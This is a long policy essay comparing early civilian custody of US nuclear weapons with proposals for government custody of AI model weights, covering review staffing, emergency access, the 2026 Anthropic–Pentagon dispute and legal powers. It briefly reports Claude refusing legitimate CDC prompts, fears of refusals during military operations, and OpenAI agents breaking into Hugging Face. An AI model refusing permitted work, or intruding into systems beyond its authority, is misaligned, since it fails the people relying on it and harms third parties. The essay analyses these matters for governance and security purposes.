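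In September 1952, Truman accepted a general rule that the Defense Department would hold the weapons stationed abroad and as many at home as it needed for readiness, while the president would still decide whether to use them. President Eisenhower then moved weapons to more and more bases. In December 1954, he approved a plan to store them at airfields in the United States as well as overseas, partly because a scattered stockpile was harder for an enemy to destroy.

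| Date | What the armed forces held | What the commission held |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Nothing, apart from short loans for training | The whole stockpile, about 13 bombs |
| Late 1950 | Non-nuclear parts overseas and at sea, and 90 sets for training | All the capsules |
| January 1953 | A few dozen complete weapons | The rest of about 1,000 |
| August 1955 | Authority to hold lower-yield weapons at home and abroad | Weapons above 600 kilotons, and a reserve |
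| February 1959 | All weapons at military bases and on ships, about 82% of the stockpile | A central reserve |
| Mid-1966 | About 94% | Up to 1,800 weapons, about 6% |
| March 1967 | All finished weapons | None |

The 1953 figures are Wellerstein's, and the others come from the official history. The stockpile grew from about 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, so the commission would have needed far more custodians to keep its original role.

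Civilian custody ended through many small decisions, each of which gave the military slightly more control, according to Wellerstein. *Guarding the guardians*, a book by the political scientist Peter Feaver, treats where to put a weapon and how ready to keep it as operational decisions. Presidents mostly faced the custody question as operational requests, each about a particular base or ship, and approving any one of them seemed to change little.

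### Civilian custodians on military bases

In 1955, Eisenhower gave the military custody of most of the weapons at its bases but left those above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, with the commission. The large bombs went to the same bases, so the commission had to send civilians to live there and guard the capsules.

The split caused trouble almost immediately. Crews had to put the capsule into a large bomb's insertion mechanism before loading the bomb onto an aircraft. If they loaded the bomb before the commission released the capsule, they had to unload it again. An aircraft that fled a likely attack with an incomplete bomb had to land at another base before it could strike. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson also complained that the presence of a civilian from the commission on a warship, however well disguised, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

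In 1956, the commission agreed to remove its civilians from ships and appoint the commanding officers as its representatives. The president extended this arrangement to all the bases in 1957. The officer who held the large bombs for the commission was now also the one who would fire them for the military. The commission still had legal custody, but no civilian controlled the officer's access to the weapons.

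The two sides also struggled to write emergency rules. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in getting and relaying permission to release the weapons. Eisenhower responded in April 1956 by making the transfer automatic in an emergency. If certain military commanders declared a defence emergency, the commission's custodians would hand every finished weapon to the military without waiting for a separate order from him. The custodians would learn of the emergency through military communications, so they depended on the military to tell them when to release the weapons.

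Under stricter rules introduced in March 1960, only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order the transfer, and the order had to include a code word that the commission had already given its custodians. The custodians could use the code word to check that an order was genuine, but they still had no authority to judge whether it was wise.

### Sealed weapons and short warnings

Newer "sealed-pit" weapons had no separate capsule for a second organisation to keep, because the factory built the nuclear core permanently into the bomb or warhead. Custodians could still hold back some other part, such as the arming plug, a small connector without which the weapon could not detonate. But fitting a plug took time, and on some missiles, removing any vital part would have slowed the launch too much.

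Warning times were shrinking too. A bomber crew in 1950 might have waited hours for a capsule to arrive by plane. By the 1960s, the United States had warheads on missiles in silos and submarines, and it might have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. According to the official history, keeping those warheads in the commission's custody would have seriously weakened the country's ability to deter or answer an attack.

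The final transfer was therefore mostly administrative. The commission's remaining weapons sat at eight military sites, where its staff duplicated the soldiers' work. In July 1966, the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the two sides signed the agreement the following month. The commission kept its role in checking the weapons' quality and modifying them.

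In Wellerstein's view, technology only partly explains why civilian custody ended. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, and later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, either because they trusted the military more or thought the issue mattered less. If civilian custody had been the government's main concern, he argues, engineers could have designed the weapons to allow it. They designed sealed weapons partly because the government had already begun to give up on separation.

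### What the visitors found in Europe

American custody was weakest in NATO. In December 1957, the United States offered to store nuclear warheads in Europe for its allies' forces. The allies would provide the storage sites and guard the perimeters, while American troops would keep the warheads and release them to the allies if war broke out.

American law prohibited any foreign government from possessing an American nuclear weapon. The military avoided the problem by saying that the United States kept "custody", a word that does not appear in the law. NATO's military headquarters defined custody to mean that nobody could take a weapon without permission except by an act of force. It didn't specify how much force, so a single armed American beside an allied aircraft could satisfy the definition, because the pilot would have to overpower him.

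This problem arose in practice because some allied aircraft had American bombs on board. In January 1960, NATO's supreme commander decided to put some allied squadrons on alert, and the alert procedures took effect in July. Two aircraft in each of these squadrons had to be ready to take off within 15 minutes, so there was no time to bring a bomb from a storage bunker.

Members of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy disagreed about when the United States lost possession of a weapon. The chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, thought that attaching a bomb to an allied aircraft created joint custody. At a hearing in February 1960, Congressman Chet Holifield accepted that an armed aircraft on the ground was almost as secure as "a soldier guarding an igloo" (a storage bunker), but he had no doubt that the Americans lost possession of the weapon once the aircraft took off. The Defense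 and State Departments insisted that the arrangements were lawful.

Some State Department officials were less confident in private. OpEdNews describes a message for General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander, about the department's need for more information. The department had to "speak with knowledge" if it was to defend the claim that custody was still adequate.

Holifield led a group from the committee on a tour of European bases late in 1960. In their report, they seriously doubted that the limited American control over weapons on alert complied with the law. The Defense Department had assured Congress in 1958 that it would keep the nuclear parts separate from aircraft and missiles, then changed the procedure without telling the committee. The group accepted that the alliance might need weapons on alert, but wanted the government to admit that this meant sharing possession and ask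 Congress to change the law. They also recommended a coded lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

Soon afterwards, the commission used its remaining power to refuse transfers. In January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower had ordered it to transfer another batch of weapons to the military. On 7 February, the commission told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that it would wait while he reviewed the order, because it was worried about sending more weapons to Europe and about the erosion of civilian control. The Pentagon protested that new missiles might be ready before their warheads were.

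Kennedy approved most of the transfer on 20 May but excluded additional weapons for allied forces. The commission then released a first instalment and asked him to clarify his terms before it released the rest, which delayed the matter into late June. According to the official history, the delay had a critical effect on war plans but did relatively little harm to the supply of weapons, mainly because the factories were so far behind schedule that there were fewer to transfer. So the commission could still make the military wait for months in peacetime, but only for weapons it had not yet handed over.

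### Coded locks

The recommended lock became known as a permissive action link, a device built into the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In April 1962, Kennedy approved more weapons for allied forces, with the weapons under American custody, and ordered the commission to develop the locks as quickly as possible. By June 1965, the policy was to fit them to weapons for allied and American forces in continental Europe, starting with those on alert.

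The locks separated having a weapon from being able to use it. Under the capsule system, the military had to wait for the capsule to arrive by plane. With a lock, the complete weapon could be on the aircraft, ready to fly, while a higher authority kept the code and sent it by radio or telephone when needed. A failure by the American sentry also mattered much less, because anyone who overpowered him couldn't readily set off the bomb.

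The locks also made a large stockpile easier to control. In May 1965, the United States had more than 5,900 nuclear weapons in Western Europe, including artillery shells and mines. Custodians couldn't practically have kept a vital part of each weapon in a separate building and still delivered it in time.

But a lock depends on communications. If the code doesn't arrive, the crew can't use the weapon, just as it couldn't without a capsule. The lock also doesn't ensure that the person with the code makes a good decision, and American civilian control now depends mainly on that person. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, although the military holds them.

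### How far the comparison with AI goes

The first difference between model weights and bombs that matters for custody is that weights can be copied. When a bomb left the commission's vaults for Guam, the president could still order it back. A custodian can't recall weights in the same way, because the firm may have kept a copy. Someone who defeats the lock on a model can also make as many copies as he likes, so a cryptographic lock on weights protects less than a permissive action link on a single bomb, unless the lock keeps working while the model runs.

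Another difference is that AI model weights are in constant use. The United States dropped no nuclear weapons in war during the 20 years of the dispute, so the harm from a slow release remained hypothetical, and the military had to rely on exercises and predictions to show that civilian custody was dangerous. An AI firm starts machines and answers customers all day, so a slow custodian would do visible damage within hours. Pressure to weaken the arrangement would probably build much faster than it did in the 1950s. But the firm and the custodian would also get constant practice, and would probably find a fault in their procedures long before a crisis.

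AI models also change much faster than nuclear weapons did. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Nuclear weapons took a little over a decade to go from hand-assembled bombs to sealed warheads, and custody arrangements did not keep up even with that pace. The agreement on the final transfer of weapons took eight months from proposal to signature, and an AI agreement that took as long could be out of date before anyone signed it.

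The two cases also differ in who has the expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the laboratories that designed the bombs, so in 1948 it understood them better than the military did. An AI developer usually understands its model best and often operates it as well, so a government custodian would have to learn from the developer. One of Truman's main reasons for refusing the generals custody was that custody and research belonged together. Applied to AI, that reason favours leaving the weights with the firm.

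The commission and the military also answered to the same president, who could settle a dispute between them with a letter. A private AI company answers to shareholders as well and can challenge the government in court. The commission was a civilian check on the armed forces, while many plans for AI would make a security agency the check on a civilian company. Someone who admires Truman's decision because it favored civilian control could reasonably oppose those plans for the same reason.

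Critics of nuclear comparisons can add that a bomb has almost no everyday use, whereas a model may help millions of people write software or study for exams. Officials who think of the model as a weapon may restrict all of it to control a small part of what it can do. This is a good argument against copying the rules of 1946 but a less persuasive reason to ignore the history, because much of what went wrong had little to do with physics. Two organisations needed the same object, and the one with the urgent task kept asking for more control over it.

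Legal custody can outlast real control, as it did with the large bombs in 1957. The commission legally held them, but its custodians were the officers who would have used them. Similarly, a government agency could hold a key to a model while the firm's engineers ran the key server and told the agency when to approve a request. An inspector checking whether the agency had real control would have to ask whether its staff could refuse a request and whether they could tell a genuine emergency from a false one.

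Overseers also need a way to find out when the arrangement changes. Congress had received clear assurances about weapons in Europe, but the military put complete bombs on allied aircraft before the committee heard about it. An AI firm under commercial pressure could make a similar change by keeping models loaded longer or moving more of its staff into the secure site. Each step might be sensible, and the custodian might not notice how much control it had lost.

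Wellerstein's point about design may be the most useful for AI. Once engineers had sealed the core into the weapon, a president who wanted civilians to hold the core separately would have needed different weapons. A government that wants to separate the weights from the people who run the model would have to require this while firms are still designing their chips and data centres. If it waits until the systems are in use, firms can correctly object that separation would make the systems too slow.

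## When the operator needs what the custodian holds

The American armed forces won custody of nuclear weapons largely by pointing to particular jobs they couldn't do in time without holding the weapons themselves. If a government custodian held an AI firm's model, the firm could make the same argument, but it would be much stronger for some jobs than for others.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists the jobs for which computer systems need direct access to weights. The people who do these jobs can often manage with less access than the systems need. An operator might receive only the model's answers, send in code for the custodian to run, have staff inside the guarded building, or hold a full copy of the weights.

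### The access each job needs

| Job | Least access that usually suffices | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Answers only | An outage within minutes |
| Repairing faults | Submitted code, or staff inside for difficult faults | Hours or days of bad answers or lost service |
| Fine-tuning | Submitted code and data | Weeks with a worse product, or with a dangerous one |
| Studying the model's internals | Submitted code for planned measurements, staff inside for exploration | Slower research, and releases based on less knowledge |
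| Training a successor | Staff inside, or a full copy of the new weights | Lost ground to rivals |
| Investigating an incident | Records, plus answers from the same version of the model | The attack goes on and evidence disappears |

The operator needs only the model's answers to serve users, but it depends on the custodian to restart failed machines and add more when demand rises. A firm that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $1.1 million an hour. Most subscribers won't cancel after an afternoon-long outage, but a hospital that has built the model into its work would notice immediately.

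Many faults are in the website or the billing system, and the operator can fix those alone. When the fault is in the software that runs the model, the number of attempts matters more than the length of any single delay. Suppose an engineer needs 12 experiments to find the cause. At ten minutes each, she finishes in two hours. If someone must first check and sign each test program, which takes a day, she needs 12 working days. Letting her into the building helps only if she is allowed to experiment freely there, and the SL5 draft forbids that beside the weights.

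Fine-tuning involves less trial and error. The operator can send in examples and settings, the custodian can run an approved training program, and the operator can judge the new version by its answers. Checking the data may be the slow part. The SL5 draft requires outside data to wait in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and human review, because an attacker could plant examples that teach the model bad behaviour. The draft concedes that automated detection can't yet stop a skilled attacker. If a reviewer spends one minute on each of 100,000 examples, the job takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person. Checking a random 1% takes only 17 hours, but if 50 of the examples are malicious, the reviewer has a 39% chance of seeing at least one.

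Researchers who study a model's internals want its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. A model with 100 layers, 10,000 numbers per layer and two bytes per number would produce two megabytes for every token. A conversation of 1,000 tokens would yield two gigabytes, which would take more than four hours to send over a link of one megabit per second, so the analysis has to run next to the model. Researchers can submit code to run there, which works well when they know what to measure, but much of this work is looking around until something seems odd.

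Training a successor does not always require the old weights. A developer can start from random weights and use the old model only to write code, produce practice problems or grade answers, which requires only the model's outputs. But the new run creates new weights, and whoever owns the machines has them from the first day. A custodian that lets the developer train elsewhere therefore holds only the old model. If the training takes place in the custodian's building, the developer needs a large part of its research staff there for months.

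An investigator first needs records of what people asked the model to do, what it wrote, which tools it used, and which versions of the model and its filters were running. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see from its own logs what reached its servers, but the agents' instructions and reasoning would be in OpenAI's records. An outside investigator would need both sets of records to reconstruct the attack, and would need to query the same version of the model to learn whether it would do the same again. Neither task requires a copy of the weights. If a custodian ran the machines, OpenAI itself might have to request its agents' records from the custodian while the intrusion was still under way.

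### Reviewing 200 changes a day

Suppose an operator wants to make 200 changes a day to the software in the guarded facility, and two of the custodian's staff must each spend half an hour reviewing every change. The reviews would take 200 person-hours a day, or the work of 25 full-time reviewers. That figure leaves out holidays, meetings and night shifts, and assumes every change passes the first time. If a quarter of the changes needed a correction and a second full review, the custodian would need about 31 reviewers.

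The main obstacle is finding reviewers who know the firm's software well enough to spot a disguised attempt to copy the weights, can pass the security checks, and are willing to review other people's code when they could earn more writing their own. Money is a smaller problem. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, 25 reviewers would cost $7.5 million a year, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions to train.

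| Reviewers | Time per review | Changes approved per day | Backlog after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 minutes | 200 | None |
| 15 | 30 minutes | 120 | 400 |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 40 | 800 |
| 5 | 6 minutes | 200 | None |

A custodian with 15 reviewers can insist on proper reviews and let the operator wait. After a week the backlog would be more than three days' work, and engineers would start to bundle small changes into large ones that are harder to check. A custodian with five reviewers can keep up if it spends only six minutes on each review, which is enough to catch a careless mistake but not the work of a patient spy. It can also let the operator's engineers approve one another's changes, which is fast and competent but means trusting the firm it was supposed to check.

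Cursory approval is probably the most likely result, because it is the hardest to detect from outside. Customers complain about a slow service, and giving the operator direct access requires an open decision. When reviews take six minutes, the service runs normally and the log still shows two signatures for every change.

The custodian can reduce the work by reviewing only the software that handles the weights. If that software accounts for one change in ten, review takes 20 person-hours a day, or two or three reviewers. This is a good reason to keep a weight enclave small. Limiting review this way helps less during a serious fault in the model, when most of the urgent changes may be to that software. AI tools could make a first check, but they also let engineers write more code to review, and a custodian that relied on the operator's own model to find flaws would again be trusting the operator.

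### The Pentagon as operator

In 2026, the American government was on the other side of this problem. Anthropic limited how customers could use its model Claude, and one customer, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the limits removed. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

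The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed uses that ordinary customers' terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

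On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive defence systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

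Anthropic refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the 27th, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation, forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, and required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

That last condition shows how hard it was for the Pentagon to do without a supplier it called a threat. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

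### What Anthropic could and could not stop

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits after it delivered a model. It could not enter the Pentagon's systems, read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before the military used it. In practice, the government side controlled a working copy, and Anthropic could rely only on its contract and the behavior it had trained into the model.

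The Pentagon still had reasons to feel dependent. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a procedure for exceptions to the two prohibitions at a meeting in December 2025. The military would have to call the company in real time to request one. This is the government's account, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If the account is accurate, the procedure had the same weakness as keeping a nuclear capsule in a distant vault, because an officer with minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

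Refusals by the model itself were another worry. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence. But a soldier may not be able to wait for a fix, as an epidemiologist usually can.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, denied the company a fair process, and misused the law at issue in her court. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

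On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the federal procurement law in the Washington case covers "any person" and so requires no hostile motive. Lin also saw retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, whereas the majority in Washington saw a response to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

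The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority also accepted the Pentagon's fear that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude’s design". The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

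The majority was right that a firm can influence a model in a building it may never enter, because training shapes how the model responds to every later request. The point about updates is weaker, because Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon can test and reject. There is a real danger that tests could still miss a refusal that occurs only in some rare wartime situation, but any supplier's model could have the same flaw.

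The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case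 Next?*).

The designation under the procurement law remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defence work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

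### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic collapsed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the agreement in an internal memo that leaked to The Information and became part of the record in Lin's court. According to the memo, OpenAI and the Pentagon claimed to have agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over a customer that Anthropic had lost hours earlier.

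Whether such a layer has any real effect depends largely on who runs it. If OpenAI runs the filters on its own cloud, it can block a request in the middle of an operation, which would give it much more power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, even if OpenAI's contract allowed every lawful use. If the Pentagon runs the filters, OpenAI depends on the military to leave them on. A permissive contract can therefore give the supplier more practical control than a strict one, and a government worried about vetoes should examine where the filters run as closely as the terms of use.

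### If the government held the weights

Some commentators think the conflict would disappear if the government had the weights. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that such a government "commands the capability on its own terms" and no longer depends on a vendor's policies or finances. He is mainly thinking of open-weight models, which no vendor can withdraw.

The Anthropic dispute is evidence against the strong version of this claim. The Pentagon already had a copy that Anthropic could neither change nor switch off, and the dispute happened anyway. The military still needed the company for the next version, for help with unwanted refusals, and for a contract that the military's own lawyers could accept. Custody of the full set of weights would let the government fine-tune away the refusals, but only if it had engineers who could do so without damaging the model.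 It would also need people to train a successor, or its model would soon fall behind.

Government custody would settle who decides how a model may be used. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) argues for government control with a story about a company that invents the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers it to President Truman with a switch that disarms it near cities. The company keeps its own bombs, without the switch. Torenberg, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks that people who object to military control should explain why anyone else deserves the power. The challenge is fair, since voters can't remove Anthropic's board and the company could change its limits at any time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a military can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

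But we can know who decides without knowing whether anything restrains the decision. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it at the time. The argument was about who could impose them. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote in a post reported by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

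If the Pentagon took full custody and later changed its mind about surveillance, nobody outside the government would have to agree, or perhaps even know. The phrase "all lawful uses" adds no limits beyond the law, and Anthropic complained that the law had fallen behind. An agency that both holds the weights and wants to use them is in the same position as the officers who kept the large bombs for the Atomic Energy Commission after 1957. Courts, legislators or a separate keyholder would have to restrain it.

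Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a more careful argument for the operator. He writes that final authority over an action should belong to the organisation that bears the consequences, because a model's maker might otherwise have "authority without consequence". He leaves the maker a strong role in deciding whether a dangerous model is fit for release. Wang is writing about businesses and promotes his own system for recording such decisions, but the principle fits some military uses quite well, since soldiers suffer when their equipment fails. It fits surveillance badly, because most of the consequences fall on the people under surveillance, who are neither the maker nor the operator.

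### Authority delegated in advance

The custodian can avoid delays by deciding in advance what the operator may do without asking. It might allow the operator to restart a crashed machine, return to the previous approved version of the software, or tighten a filter. These actions are easy to reverse and give nobody a new copy of the weights. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have handled exceptions the same way, with a contract that permitted automatic defence against incoming missiles but kept the ban on other autonomous weapons. Officers would then not have had to phone for permission.

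The custodian keeps full control of everything outside the list and gives up prior control of everything on it. Much depends on who can trigger the authority. Under Eisenhower's 1956 rule, military commanders themselves declared the emergency that gave them the bombs. An AI custodian should prefer a trigger it can check, although even a technical trigger can give a false signal. If the operator may act alone whenever the custodian's server is silent for 15 minutes, the operator can create that silence by unplugging its own cable. The machines would have to try several independent routes before treating the custodian as unreachable.

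### Time-limited emergency release

In an unforeseen emergency, the custodian can grant the operator wider access for a fixed period and log how the operator uses it. The SL5 draft lists the model's availability as an aim, alongside secrecy and integrity, but has no such procedure. A workable rule would name the people who can declare an emergency, end the access automatically after perhaps 48 hours, store the log where the operator can't edit it, and require an independent review within days.

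How much separation remains depends on what the custodian releases. If engineers get permission to run unsigned diagnostic programs on sealed machines that still limit outgoing data, most of the protection stays in place, and the custodian can withdraw the permission later. If they get the weights in readable form, nobody can prove that they deleted every copy, so the time limit can't be enforced and the log is useful only for assigning blame.

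The frequency of emergencies also matters. One 48-hour release a month gives the operator wide access for 24 days a year. One a week gives it 104 days, and the emergency route has become a normal way of working. If releases become more frequent, the custodian should ask whether its ordinary reviews are too slow before it accuses the operator of cheating.

### Custodian staff on site

Reviewers who work in the same building as the engineers can answer in minutes and see for themselves whether a fault is real. Keeping two on duty at all hours takes 336 person-hours a week, or between eight and nine people, and perhaps ten or eleven with leave and illness. That staffing is manageable for one facility, but it covers only emergencies, since two people can't also review 200 changes a day.

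The separation can weaken in practice even while it remains complete on paper. The custodian's reviewers would eat lunch with the operator's engineers, depend on them for explanations, and perhaps hope for jobs at the firm. A custodian can rotate its staff and ban them from joining the operator for a few years. But newcomers understand the software less well, so they are more likely either to approve everything or to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Rotation is still the best remedy during difficult repairs, when the custodian has to understand the problem before it can decide sensibly.

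### A reserve copy

The operator could also keep a spare model for use when the custodian is unreachable. If the spare is a copy of the current model, sealed so that any use leaves a trace, it almost completely solves the problem of outages. But it leaves very little separation, because the operator can break the seal whenever it is willing to face the consequences. It also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

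An older, weaker model is a much better reserve. The custodian keeps sole control of the newest model, and customers get somewhat worse answers during an outage instead of none. The operator has to keep enough machines ready for the switch and test the older model with current software, or the reserve may fail when it is needed. The older model can't do jobs that only the newest one can do, and it won't help engineers who are trying to repair the newest model, since they still need the custodian's staff present.

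## Legal powers to take custody and limits on the custodian

Congress has not passed a law on government custody of model weights. A president who wanted custody could use the government's buying power and several older laws, but these would mostly give the government a copy of a model or a say in how it is used. To take the weights away from a firm, so that the firm needed the government's permission to get them back, the government would almost certainly need a new law and might have to compensate the firm.

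### Contracts, priority orders and export licences

The simplest way for a government to take custody of model weights is to buy a copy. An agency can ask a firm to deliver its weights to a government network, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, and a firm that refuses loses the sale. Defence procurement rules usually give the government the same licence to commercial software as other customers, but broader rights to software whose development it paid for. Private investors paid for today's frontier models, so the government's default rights to them are weak. It could negotiate much stronger rights by funding the next training run.

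An agency can also threaten to stop buying from a firm, but the firm may still refuse to comply and go to court. Anthropic did this in its dispute with the Pentagon, relying on both the First Amendment and procurement law, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more forceful. It lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A firm that sells only access to its models could argue that it doesn't supply weights, and one with usage limits could argue that they are part of its regular terms. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

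The original act also let the president requisition property for defence in return for compensation, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Presidents can still use the act to demand information. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of the largest models to report who possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

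The government can use export controls to stop a firm from sending weights abroad or sharing them with foreigners, and to attach security conditions to a licence, but not to make the firm hand over its weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, then announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. The department used its export powers again in June 2026 to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The export law exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary lawsuits that companies bring against agencies, so a firm challenging one has to rely mainly on constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

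### Seizure and the Atomic Energy Act

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. A president who seized a firm's servers without that authority would face the same objection.

The mills went back to their owners after the ruling. A court could also order an agency to return a model, but it couldn't be sure that the agency had deleted every copy. A firm would therefore have to block the transfer before it happened, perhaps within hours.

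Even milder controls may need new legislation. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that Congress would have to authorise any system of government approval for new models. Courts are reluctant to find such large powers in old laws. Mark and Scher also worry that agencies write rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

Congress has created a government monopoly on a dangerous material before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and promised compensation to anyone who already had some. The 1954 version of the act allowed private firms to run reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964.

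A similar law for AI could give a public body title to the most dangerous models and license firms to hold and run them. This would keep the models in service, but it would do little to prevent theft of the models or misuse by the firms. It would also be much more expensive than it was in 1946, when the government had built almost the whole nuclear industry itself.

### Compensation for a model

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Just compensation is usually the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the rule probably covers weights a firm keeps secret.

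It is harder to say whether the government can avoid paying by requiring a copy of the weights as a condition of a licence. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto had given regulators secret data to register its pesticides. The US Supreme Court ruled that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if the company had known about the disclosure rules when it applied.

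In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), by contrast, the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, and argued that they had accepted this in return for being allowed to sell the rest. The Court rejected this argument because selling raisins is ordinary business, not a special government benefit. Advocates of custody would compare a frontier model to a pesticide, while the firms would compare it to raisins. The pesticide comparison seems closer for a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but it is much weaker for one that people mostly use to write emails.

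The amount of compensation would depend on what the firm lost. The firm would lose little if the government kept a test copy in a vault, unless somebody stole it. If an agency held the only key, a court might find that it had taken the whole model, even though the firm kept title. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture, the Supreme Court found a taking even though the raisin growers kept a claim to part of the proceeds.

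Courts are less likely to award compensation for a temporary safety order that leaves the weights with the firm than for government custody of them. A firm that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $520 million in sales during a 19-day stoppage, as long as Fable's, and might recover none of it. The government therefore has a financial reason to issue such orders rather than take custody.

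### Free-speech objections

Firms could also argue that government control of their models restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them to students. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, since nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read.

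They rely partly on a case about encryption software written by Daniel Bernstein. In 1999, a federal appeals panel protected his source code, which other programmers could read, but did not extend this protection to object code. The ruling isn't binding because the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

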